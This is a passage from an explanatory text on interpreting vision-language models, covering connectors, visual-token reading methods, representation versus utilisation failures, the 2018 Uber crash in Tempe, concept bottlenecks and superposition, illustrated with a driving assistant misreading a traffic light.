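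The developer has to rely on probes to study the encoder's output. It could photograph several hundred red and green lights from different distances, fit a probe to the patch embeddings, and sort the results on new photographs by the width of the light in pixels. If the probe does well at a given width, the colour, or something that goes with it, is still recoverable there. Failure is weaker evidence that the colour is lost, because a more flexible probe might succeed where a simple one fails, as it did with race in the embeddings that Kim and colleagues had cleaned. Still, if every probe the developer tries does no better than chance below three pixels and the assistant still confidently answers "red", the developer has no evidence that the answer comes from the lamp and not, possibly, from the brake lights of the cars in front.

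## How image features are translated for a language model

### How the connector learns

The connector takes the encoder's 576 patch embeddings, *v*₁ to *v*₅₇₆, and applies the same function to each of them:

*p*ᵢ = proj(*v*ᵢ)

Each *p*ᵢ is a visual token. The simplest connector has a single layer of weights, and others have two or three. The program then places the visual tokens in front of the embeddings of the question's *m* words and passes the whole row to the language model:

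[*p*₁, …, *p*₅₇₆, *e*₁, …, *e*ₘ]

The language model then processes the visual tokens with the same layers it uses for words. Attention, the operation that lets one position in the sequence draw on others, carries information from the image patches to the question and the answer.

A single-layer connector usually loses no information. It turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, and unless its weights are degenerate, anyone who has the weights can calculate *v*ᵢ from *p*ᵢ. So if the encoder kept the lamp's colour, the visual tokens still contain it, though possibly in a form that the language model cannot use.

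Training works the same way with captions as with questions and answers. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, trained connectors on 96,000 examples, with captions that averaged 167 words. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the right word's probability, now summed over the caption's words *y*ₜ, each given the image and the words before it:

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, image)

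The encoder and the language model stay frozen. The loss formula contains the caption's words but no target for any visual token. Nobody specifies that the token for the patch with the lamp should resemble the embedding of "red", "lamp" or any other word. Two different sets of visual tokens that lead to the same word probabilities have the same loss. The developer therefore has to find out afterwards what the tokens stand for, if they stand for anything that has a name.

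### Three ways to read a visual token

The usual approach is to compare the token with vectors whose meaning is already known. Take a visual token *h*, either at the input or after some layer of the language model, and a collection of reference vectors *r*, each with a word attached. Score *h* against every reference vector and list the words with the highest scores. The score is often the cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths and compares only their directions:

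cos(*h*, *r*) = (*h* · *r*) / (|*h*| |*r*|)

The oldest choice of reference vectors is the language model's table of word embeddings. A second method, the logit lens, takes the vectors that the model uses to score possible next words at its last layer. It multiplies *h* by each of them, as if the layer under study were the last. LatentLens, a method from Krojer and colleagues, uses the model's activations for words in context. They ran nearly three million short image descriptions through the model and stored these activations at eight layers.

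A toy example with two numbers per vector shows why it matters which text vectors a visual token is compared with. Suppose the visual token is (3, 4), the embedding of "red" is (1, 0) and that of the fragment "ing" is (0, 1). The token's cosine similarity is 0.6 with "red" and 0.8 with "ing", so the nearest embedding is that of a meaningless fragment. But after a few layers, the model may have turned the "red" in "a red traffic light" into (4, 3). The visual token's similarity to this vector is 0.96, so it is now interpreted as "red".

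In one of Krojer and colleagues' examples, a patch of a church tower matched "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". A patch of another building matched "stories" in "building with many stories", where the context shows that "stories" means floors. When an image contained the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". The logit lens is built to find the next word, so "potato" is a sensible result, but it would mislead a developer who took it for a description of the patch.

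### Readable with one method, opaque with another

Krojer and colleagues compared the three methods on 15 vision-language models. For nine of them, the controlled set, they trained a connector between each of three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) and each of three language models. The other six were finished models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. For the controlled set, they sampled 100 patches from 100 images and read each patch at nine layers.

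GPT-5, the judge, received the image with the region marked and the five best words from one method. It counted the token as interpretable if at least one word was related to the image. The researchers checked 1,020 of these verdicts and agreed with 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement.

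| Method | Reference vectors | Score | Tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest word embedding | The model's input vocabulary | Cosine similarity | 32% |
| Logit lens | The model's output vocabulary | Product | 24% |
| LatentLens | Words inside image descriptions, from eight layers | Cosine similarity | 68% |

These are averages over all models and layers, and the results differ a lot between models. LatentLens made 86% of tokens readable in one version of Molmo but only about a third in the two finished models with 32 and 34 billion parameters.

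The criterion is also generous, because a word can count without naming something visible in the patch. Of the LatentLens words that the judge accepted, 65% named something visible in the patch, 19% were loosely associated with it, and 16% named something elsewhere in the picture. LatentLens has another advantage because its words all come from descriptions of images, whereas the other two methods also search through bits of computer code and foreign words. But this can't explain most of the gap. In the one pair that the researchers followed through training, LatentLens made only 12% of tokens readable after 100 steps, when the connector had learned almost nothing, compared with about 71% at the end.

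Earlier work used older methods, such as the logit lens, and concluded that visual tokens are rarely interpretable. But when LLaMA3 was paired with DINOv2, the logit lens found 7.2% of tokens readable and LatentLens found 77.4%, using the same weights, images and layers. Krojer describes believing the earlier papers and spending months on artificial images of coloured squares before trying the simplest test on ordinary photographs. So when a method finds nothing readable in a layer, the developer has learned that this method fails there, but another method may still work. Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person and a time. For learned modules, it makes sense to define it relative to the method used to study them as well.

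### Sink, dead and alive tokens

Reading tokens one at a time doesn't show whether the language model needs all of them. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) grouped the visual tokens of the CLIP-based LLaVA-1.5 by similarity. They labelled the groups with EmbedLens, their version of the nearest-embedding method, and found three kinds of token.

- **Sink tokens** are almost identical in every image. Some have unusually large values in the encoder, and others attract a lot of attention inside the language model. Their nearest words are fragments such as "igh" and "jav".
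- **Dead tokens** are also nearly the same from image to image, but they attract little attention. They make up about 30% of the total.
- **Alive tokens** change with the image and lie closer to the embeddings of words. About 60% of the tokens are of this kind.

Fan and colleagues then deleted tokens before they reached the language model and measured the effect on a range of benchmarks. The full model's average score was 52.7. It rose to 52.8 without the sink tokens and to 53.7 without the dead tokens, but fell to 50.1 when the researchers deleted the same number of other tokens at random. On tasks where the model has to locate an object, deleting the dead tokens raised the score from 54.0 to 57.7. Because pruning is an intervention, these results are better evidence of what the tokens contribute than any list of nearest words. However, a deletion that doesn't lower the average score may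 still matter for a few pictures.

The three groups may also occur only in older encoders. Fan and colleagues found no such repetitive clusters in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, so a developer shouldn't assume that 40% of the tokens in a current model are dispensable.

Fan and colleagues' 60% and Krojer and colleagues' 68% for LatentLens measure different things. The 60% is the share of input tokens in LLaVA-1.5 that vary with the image. The 68% is the share of tokens, across 15 models and many layers, for which a judge accepted one of five words. An alive token can be unreadable, and a dead one may count as readable if one of its words happens to fit the picture. Fan and colleagues also ran a much stricter reading test, checking whether a labelled object's label was among the nearest words for the tokens inside its outline. This worked for only about 2% of the tokens at the input, rising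 to about 10% after the seventh layer.

Both teams found that visual tokens already resemble the language model's middle-layer representations when they enter it. In Krojer and colleagues' models, the closest matches for tokens at the input often came from layers 8 to 16. Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that the visual tokens skipped the first layers. The average score was 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5, slightly better than the original, and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10.

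The length of the vectors helps explain this. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives. An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 1 turns it by 45 degrees, but turns a vector of length 100 by only about half a degree. Visual tokens are often ten to a hundred times as long as word embeddings, so the early layers barely change them. When Fan and colleagues shrank the tokens to a hundredth of their length, the early layers did change them, and the model understood pictures less well. The mismatch also suggests why the table of word embeddings, which belongs to the very start of the model, is poorly suited to interpreting visual tokens.

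### Do vision and language models converge?

Surprisingly, such a small connector can work even when the encoder and the language model were trained separately. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offer a possible explanation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that because images and texts are both products of the same world, networks that learn to model either one well end up with similar representations of that world. The more tasks a network has to solve, the fewer representations work for all of them, and larger networks are more likely to find one that does.

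To test this, Huh and colleagues took images with captions from Wikipedia. They used a vision model to list each image's nearest neighbours and a language model to list its caption's nearest neighbours. They then measured how much the two lists overlapped. If each list has ten entries and three match, the overlap is 0.3. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones also agreed more with each other.

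*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) argues that image and text representations can't fully agree because pictures and captions contain different information. Two photographs of city streets had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about a spire at night, had a similarity of only 0.44. Two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, while their captions had a similarity of 0.97. Image and caption similarities differed by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs in the paper's collection.

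If each pair of concepts were as similar in one model as in the other, a rotation could turn one model's representation into the other's. Gideoni and colleagues found that these similarities differ about three times as much between a vision model and a text model as between two models of the same kind. But the models of the same kind were closely related, such as a larger and a smaller DINOv3. Between two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, the difference was more than three times as large as between the vision and text models. The measure therefore seems to reflect how a model was trained at least as much as whether it was trained on pictures or text.

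Gideoni and colleagues' second argument uses analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. Text models recovered more than 75% of 15,455 analogies, and vision models recovered fewer than 45%. They conclude that no linear map can carry every concept across, but their theorem is narrower because it depends on the direction of the map. They give an example with four concepts that one model represents as 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another as (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2), where the second number might record the lighting. No linear map leads from the first model to the second, because the first doesn't record the lighting. A linear map can go from the second to the first by dropping the second number. Analogies that exist in text but not in vision therefore rule out an exact linear map from language to vision, whereas the connector maps from vision to language.

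The strongest evidence against full convergence comes from an experiment by Gideoni and colleagues. They trained a LLaVA model with an encoder trained only on images, and removed a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, from the paired images and texts. The encoder could recognise these things and the language model had learned the words for them. If the two representations matched, a connector trained on everything else should have translated the missing concepts too. The model named them in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. It described an umbrella as a colourful kite and a pizza as a large round pie with a crust, though the pizza description was close and still counted as a failure. In a much smaller model whose encoder and language model both stayed frozen, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%.

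Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models with different encoders. Models whose encoders agreed more with the language model did better on four benchmarks of typical vision failures, including the image pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, but agreement had almost no correlation with scores on two reasoning tests. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that repairing the mismatch would reduce the failures.

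Newer evidence also supports convergence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed, for each word, the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from a text-only language model's directions to those for Qwen3-VL's image patches. They then used the rotation to carry over the difference between "elephant" and "dog", two words left out of the fitting. When they added the result to the patches of a photograph of a dog, Qwen3-VL answered "elephant". Qwen3-VL's training on paired images and text could explain the match, but held-out words also carried over to image classifiers that had not been trained on text.

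The two sides partly disagree about how much a match has to preserve. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the original hypothesis is one of very strong agreement, while the evidence for it, neighbour overlap, is a weak criterion. They describe a more modest "Aristotelian" version, proposed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), that limits the convergence to local neighbourhoods. When chance effects are corrected for, neighbour overlap still grows with model size, but a measure that compares all similarities at once largely stops growing. Gideoni and colleagues accept that partial alignment probably exists.

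Partial alignment would explain why small connectors work, but it gives the developer little assurance about anything missing from the training pairs. Murphy and Brostow's result suggests that some of the shared structure extends to new concepts, but ordinary connector training may not use it. If the street photographs never showed a temporary traffic light on a trailer, the assistant may fail to name one even though the encoder can distinguish it from other objects and the language model can describe it.

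### What a matching word tells the developer

Suppose the developer applies LatentLens to the patch with the lit lamp and gets "red". For several reasons, this token may still not give the language model the information that the lamp is red.

A search for the nearest word always returns one, however far away it is. When Krojer and colleagues first looked up the nearest word embeddings in one model, the similarities were between about 0.07 and 0.15. The best match among 50,000 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would reach about 0.07 by chance. Many of the words still made sense, so they weren't just noise, but the image and word vectors were far from interchangeable. LatentLens finds closer matches, with similarities around 0.4 in the better cases, but even these leave most of the image token's direction unexplained.

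The words also depend on how the connector was trained. When Krojer and colleagues retrained the same connector from a different random start, on average only half of the five nearest words for a token stayed the same, although just as many tokens were readable. The new words were mostly close in meaning to the old ones. When they trained a connector to answer only whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture, none of the original words remained, and the share of readable tokens fell from 72% to 38%. That connector's tokens must still have carried the information the model used to locate objects, but the readable ones matched generic words like "upper" and "background".

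Readability also does not show how well the system works. Connectors for DINOv2 produced tokens about as readable as the others, but the resulting captions averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for CLIP and SigLIP. Krojer and colleagues say they did not study whether their readings affect what the model does.

Fan and colleagues showed a model a green digit 9 on a green background and asked for the digit's colour. The model answered "green", although EmbedLens found no word related to green in the digit's token at any layer. The model still answered "green" when they painted the digit blue, but when they changed the background instead, the answer changed with it. A developer who had only looked up the nearest words would have had no reason to suspect that the answer depended on the background.

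A matching word gives the developer a hypothesis about one token, and testing it requires an intervention. The developer could take two photographs of the same traffic light, one red and one green, and swap only the visual tokens of the patch that contains the lamps. If the model's answers don't change, either the colour is reaching the language model through other tokens or the model isn't using it.

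## What goes wrong when one module hands its results to another

Suppose the assistant answers "green" at a red light, and the developer has already ruled out a fault in the camera and the resizing code. Two failures could still explain the answer. In a representation failure, the visual tokens lack the evidence that the light was red. In a utilisation failure, the tokens contain that evidence, but the language model doesn't use it. Both failures produce the same answer but need different repairs. A better encoder might fix a representation failure but would do little for a utilisation failure.

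### Modules that pass their own tests

Testing each module separately may not find the fault. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) show why in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*. They drew 768 simple scatter plots, each with 1 to 16 coloured shapes on a grid, and asked three vision-language models to count the shapes, give the position of one or work out the distance between two.

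Probes read the position of every shape from each of the three vision encoders with 100% accuracy, even for positions left out of the probes' training. The language models in LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision could do much of the arithmetic, since both systems did substantially better on the questions when the researchers supplied the correct coordinates as text. But the assembled systems often got the coordinates wrong. When asked to list them, LLaMA-3.2 was right 91% of the time on the simplest plots and 20% on crowded ones, and LLaVA-OneVision never did better than 60%. The third system, InternVL3, listed coordinates almost perfectly, so not every system of this kind has this fault.

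It is hard to say which of the two failures this is, because the answer depends on where the developer looks for the evidence. Judging by the encoder's output, the evidence was encoded but not used. But inside LLaVA-OneVision's language model, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply and did not recover, so the evidence was partly missing there, or at least in a form that a simple probe could not read. Even 100% probe accuracy on the encoder's output does not show that the next module could use the positions in that form.

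Correcting what one module passes to the next does not always help either. The researchers also asked about overall patterns in plots of up to 128 points, such as whether the correlation was above 0.5. The models' answers were consistently worse when they were given the correct coordinates. Training the models on 100,000 examples of both kinds of question raised their average scores from 54–67% to 78–86%, which is still well short of perfect on plots that most people would find easy.

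### How often was the evidence there?

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to measure what share of a model's errors are utilisation failures. Their opening example is a red traffic light that a model calls green. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs, each time with a list of possible answers. People had already outlined each object and labelled its properties.

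The probe VELens checks for the right answer in the visual tokens inside the object's outline. At each layer of the language model, it uses the logit lens to rank the words in the vocabulary. For a question about colour, a token's score is the share of the other colour words that rank below the right one. If "red" ranks above eight of ten other colours, the score is 0.8. VELens averages these scores over the object's tokens at each layer, and a small trained formula turns the layer averages into a yes or no. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. VELens counts the evidence as present only if both checks succeed.

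In these models, the image comes before the question and tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so the visual tokens can't contain information from the question. On held-out photographs, the best combination of the two probes had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. Veikherman and colleagues then applied the method to the questions the models got wrong, and it found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

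These figures would be the true shares only if the probe never made a mistake. It may miss evidence that is there, or find the right answer for the wrong reason. To allow for this, the researchers derived limits from two altered versions of each picture. One makes the object harder to see and the other makes it stand out, but neither changes the right answer. Let *n* be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence in the original picture, and *n*₋ the share after weakening. Let *d* be the share in which it does find evidence, and *d*₊ the share after strengthening. The true share of utilisation failures, μ, then satisfies

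1 − *n* / *n*₋ ≤ μ ≤ *d* / *d*₊

Suppose the assistant has made 100 errors about traffic lights. The developer blurs the light in each picture to weaken the evidence, and highlights it to strengthen the evidence.

| Version of the picture | Probe finds evidence | Probe finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 |
| Light blurred | 30 | 70 |
| Light highlighted | 95 | 5 |

The lower limit is 1 − 20/70, or about 71%, and the upper limit is 80/95, or about 84%. The lower limit assumes that when the evidence is missing, the probe finds nothing at least 70% of the time, as it does with the blurred pictures. If more than 20/70 of the errors lacked the evidence, the probe would then have found nothing in more than 20 of them. The upper limit assumes that when the evidence is there, the probe finds it at least as often as in the highlighted pictures.

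The theorem depends on these two assumptions, and the one behind the lower limit can fail. Suppose the visual tokens show that the object is a traffic light but not which lamp is lit. The words "red", "green" and "yellow" may then all rank high because they are associated with traffic lights. "Red" would outrank most other colours, and the probe might report evidence for red where there is none. Blurring the light until it is hard to recognise also removes this false clue, so the probe finds no evidence in a larger share of the blurred pictures than of the originals that lack it, which makes the lower limit too high. A developer can check for this by also probing for a wrong answer. If the probe finds evidence for "green" as readily as for "red", it has detected only that the object is a traffic light.

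Veikherman and colleagues weakened the evidence by adding moderate noise to the object and strengthened it by blurring everything else. The lower limits were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper limits are not very informative, because blurring the surroundings hardly changed how often the probe found the evidence.

The conclusion that most errors are utilisation failures depends more on the assumption for Qwen than for LLaVA. The published figures imply that, once the noise was added, the probe found no evidence in about 69% of LLaVA's errors and 77% of Qwen's. For the lower limit to guarantee that more than half of the errors are utilisation failures, the probe has to find no evidence in at least 31% of the LLaVA errors that truly lack it, and in at least 60% of those for Qwen. The conclusion for LLaVA can therefore hold even if the probe often detects evidence that isn't there.

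The researchers also tried to repair the errors by multiplying the attention from the words to the object's tokens by about seven at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found the evidence and 12% of those in which it had not. The difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, since extra attention can only help if the evidence is there. But the probe seems to have missed some evidence in the second group, unless those corrections were lucky guesses, and three quarters of the supposed utilisation failures stayed wrong. The change also spoiled almost 5% of the answers that had been right, and it requires someone to mark the object first, which a driving assistant can't rely on the driver to do.

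Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and the questions cover three simple properties of single objects. VELens does not measure relations between objects, such as which of two cars is closer. The percentages therefore should not be applied to another system, though a developer with a full copy of that system's language model could repeat the measurement.

### When blurring the evidence changes nothing

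A simpler test needs no probe. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurs the part of the picture that a question is about and measures how much the model's output moves. If *p*(*a*) is the probability of the next word *a* with the original picture and *p*′(*a*) the probability with the blurred one, the Visual Sensitivity Index is

VSI = Σₐ *p*(*a*) · log( *p*(*a*) / *p*′(*a*) )

The index is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Zhang calls a sample insensitive if the index is below 0.05. With two possible answers, the index reaches 0.05 when the probability of the favoured answer drops from 0.90 to 0.78, so a sample can count as insensitive even though its output changed noticeably.

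Zhang tested six vision-language models on three collections of questions about pictures. Depending on the model and the collection, between 40% and 97% of the samples were insensitive. In a smaller test with one of the models, Qwen3-VL, blurring the whole picture left only 6% of samples insensitive, so that model was using the pictures in some way. The same samples tended to be insensitive across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, although most of the models have different encoders.

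Zhang interprets the insensitive samples as cases where the model fails to use the visual information it has, and some probably are. On 11 samples, three models were all confidently wrong, and each of these samples was among the least sensitive fifth for all three. Zhang shows six of them, in which every model gave its wrong answer a probability above 0.99, and that probability hardly changed when the relevant region was blurred. A developer who relied on the models' probabilities would miss such errors.

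But an answer can also stay the same because it should. A blurred bus still looks like a bus, and if there is no spoon in the picture, blurring any region should not change the answer to whether there is one. Shared insensitivity may partly reflect how much a blur hides in a given picture. The error rates fit this more modest reading. On questions about which objects are present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of samples and on none of the most sensitive fifth. The order was reversed on the image pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, where it was wrong on 15% of the least sensitive samples and 25% of the most sensitive.

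To find out whether the information was lost before it reached the language model, Zhang trained a probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred pictures from clean ones. All six probes used the same 83 pictures, those for which Qwen3-VL had an index below 0.05, and were right 72% to 79% of the time. The models' most likely answer changed for only 2% to 11% of the pictures (two to nine of them). Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a "gap" of 0.66 to 0.71 between the encoder and the language model.

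Subtracting the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy exaggerates the difference between them. Half the pictures shown to the probe were blurred, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5, while the rate of changed answers can be as low as zero. A useless probe and a model that never changed its answer would therefore have a gap of about 0.5. Rescaling the accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1 shrinks the gap to between 0.38 and 0.47. Qwen3-VL's rate of changed answers is also low partly because the pictures were selected for having little effect on its output.

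Rescaling doesn't fix a deeper problem, which is that the probe is tested on detecting the blur while the model is tested on answering the question. The gap would be largest for an ideal model, one whose encoder registered every blur and which still recognised every bus.

For the driving assistant, repainting the lamp is a better test than blurring it, because repainting changes the right answer. If the assistant's answer stays the same, VELens or a probe trained on the connector's output could help show whether the new colour reached the language model.

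### Language models that repair what they receive

Other studies show language models improving on what they are given. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied the numbers that attention retrieves from the image positions in LLaVA-OneVision. They tested how well these numbers support six visual tasks, such as outlining an object or matching the same point in two photographs. The best set inside the language model did better than the connector's output on all six. On matching points, for example, it was right 46.1% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the connector's output. The comparison somewhat favors the language model because the researchers picked the best set from every layer, but the improvement is too consistent to come from that alone.

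The encoder had started as a copy of SigLIP, and adapting it to work with the language model had made it worse at all six tasks. The repair was incomplete, since on three of the tasks the original SigLIP still did better than anything inside the language model. Liu and colleagues also blocked the last ten layers from using image positions whose activations hardly varied from picture to picture, and the model's answers improved. Some of what the language model retrieved from the image in those layers had therefore been making its answers worse.

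The researchers then compared the language model's answers with the answers its own activations could support. In one test, the model had to choose which of two paintings matched a third in style. In 33.3% of the questions, the image activations pointed to the right painting but the model named the wrong one. With only two options, some of these cases would be expected by luck. The model was wrong on 46.2% of the questions, so activations with no information about style would have pointed to the right painting in half of those, or about 23% of all questions. The excess over luck is about 10 percentage points, which still indicates unused evidence, but far less than the 33.3% suggests.

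Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied how LLaVA-style models built on CLIP identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's tail. A patch of fur is hard to identify without seeing the rest of the cat, so the model has to combine information from several patches. The researchers stopped patches from sharing information in the encoder, in the language model or in both, and used the logit lens to check whether the word "tail" still ranked high for the patches that showed the tail.

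Blocking the exchange in the language model made little difference, which suggests that the encoder had already done the necessary processing. When the exchange was blocked in the encoder instead, the language model largely made up for it, an ability the first test alone would not have revealed. Only blocking both led to a collapse. The work a module does can therefore depend on the state of the module before it, and a developer who studies the language model behind a good encoder may not discover what it would do behind a poor one.

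This kind of help has limits. Takishita and colleagues measured how readable the patches were, not whether the answers were correct, and a language model can't rebuild a detail that no patch contains. Training on pictures also doesn't always help with other kinds of input. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) found in *A Failure of Imagination* that models which counted shapes well in a drawing did no better than their text-only counterparts when given the same drawing as a list of coordinates.

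### The crash in Tempe

All these modules exchange lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, but modules that exchange plain labels can fail in a similar way. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

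The car's software worked in stages. One part detected objects with radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras. It gave each object a class, such as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". The next part used each object's class and past positions to predict where it would go. A third part planned the car's movement around these predictions. Engineers could read everything that passed between the stages.

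The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was more than 100 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
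| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving in the car's lane |

She was walking steadily across the road the whole time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and treated her as a new object, with no history and so no measured direction. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

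The prediction stage had the positions it needed to predict that the woman with the bicycle was crossing, but discarded them because her label changed. This is close to a utilisation failure, although a handwritten rule caused it and every value involved was readable. Because the prediction stage started again after each change, switching her label from "vehicle" to "bicycle" was worse than a steady error would have been. If the software had called her a bicycle throughout, it could at least have kept track of her movement. Someone who scores the detector picture by picture may see the switch as only a small mistake.

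The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency action for one second, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. It then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because the design allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision. Uber had also set the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 runs and cut the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the rest.

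The design relied on the human operator to step in, and she had been looking at her phone. The Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The one-second delay made sense if the operator was alert, and switching off Volvo's braking made sense if Uber's software could brake in time, so someone who examined each design choice separately could have approved them all.

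### Making modules communicate in concepts

Readable labels did have one advantage in Tempe. The investigators could follow the failure in steps of a fraction of a second and name the rule that caused it, which nobody could do so easily with 576 visual tokens. Some researchers therefore want to force learned modules to communicate in terms that people understand. Koh, Nguyen, Tang and colleagues (2020) set out the standard version in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A first network *g* turns the picture *x* into a list of concepts *c*, and a second network *f* gives the answer *y* from those concepts alone:

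*c* = *g*(*x*),  *y* = *f*(*c*)

In a bottleneck version of the driving assistant, the first network might output "traffic light ahead: 0.98, red lamp lit: 0.95, green lamp lit: 0.02", and the second would turn these values into an answer. If the assistant answered "green" at a red light, the developer could check the concept values directly, without a probe. A wrong value for the red lamp would point to a representation failure in the first network, and correct values would point to a utilisation failure in the second. The developer could also correct a concept's value by hand and see whether the answer changed.

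Koh and colleagues tried this on X-rays of knees, with concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of birds, with concepts such as wing colour. Correcting a few concepts by hand did improve the models' answers. The bottleneck cost some accuracy on the birds. An ordinary network identified about 82% of the species, and a bottleneck model whose two networks were trained separately identified about 76%. Training them together recovered most of the loss, with about 80% correct. Joint training adds two losses:

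*L* = *L*(answer) + λ · *L*(concepts)

The number λ sets how much weight the loss gives to getting the concepts right relative to getting the answer right. If λ is small, training can lower the total loss by making the first network's concepts slightly less accurate but slightly more useful to the second network.

The concepts can then carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage. A yes or no carries at most one bit, but a probability with two decimals can take 101 values, enough for more than six bits. For example, the first network might learn to output 0.95 for a red light with a queue of cars and 0.97 for a red light on an empty road. A person would read both as "red", but the second network could use the difference to tell whether cars are waiting.

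Leakage doesn't require joint training. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a test with handwritten digits. The first network estimated two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and the second network used those estimates to tell even digits from odd ones. The researchers then used only digits that were neither 4s nor 5s. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have done no better than chance. It did clearly better because the first network's probabilities varied with the shape of the digit, and the second network had learned to use that variation.

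Rounding each probability to yes or no would have stopped the leak in this test, since every digit would have produced the same two answers. Rounding is less effective when there are many concepts. Three concepts for the red, yellow and green lamps of a traffic light allow eight combinations of yes and no, but a working light uses only a few of them. Two networks trained together could use a combination such as "red and green both lit" to pass on unrelated information. Rounding can also remove useful information. If the first network outputs 0.55 for red and 0.45 for green, the second should receive that uncertainty, but after rounding it receives only "red".

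A developer who adopts a bottleneck therefore needs to test whether the concept values encode only what their names describe. One test uses photographs that all have the same correct concepts. The developer trains a probe to predict, from the first network's concept values, something they should not reveal, such as the number of cars in the picture. If the probe does better than guessing, the values are leaking extra information. A second test replaces the first network's concepts with correct ones and runs the second network again. The answers should improve or stay the same. If they get worse, the second network was probably relying on something other than the named concepts.

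## How much of a learned module can be read from its internals

The language model in the driving assistant has no bottleneck of named concepts, but the developer has a full copy of it and can save every activation, so the developer could try to read the model as it stands. The obvious place to start is the neuron, a single unit of a network. Each layer of a language model has an attention step and a block called an MLP, and the neurons are the units inside the MLP. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has about 459,000 neurons.

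*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes what a readable neuron would look like. A neuron for "blue" would have a large positive value whenever the word at that position is "blue" and stay close to zero otherwise. Changing its value would also push the model's output towards or away from blue things. Researchers found some neurons like this in early image models, but many others showed what they call polysemanticity, meaning that they responded strongly to things with no apparent connection, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

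### Three features in two numbers

The explanation that much of the field accepted is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature then corresponds to a direction, a particular mixture of neuron values. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this happens in small artificial networks. Their network squeezes a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list *h* and then tries to recover the original:

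*h* = *Wx*,  *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of *W* is the direction for one feature. Suppose there are three features, "red light", "dog" and "snow", but *h* has only two numbers. The network could store two features perfectly and drop the third. It could also keep all three by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart:

*W*₁ = (1, 0),  *W*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  *W*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

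With *b* set to zero, this is what comes back:

| Present in the picture | Stored numbers *h* | Before ReLU | Recovered *x*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
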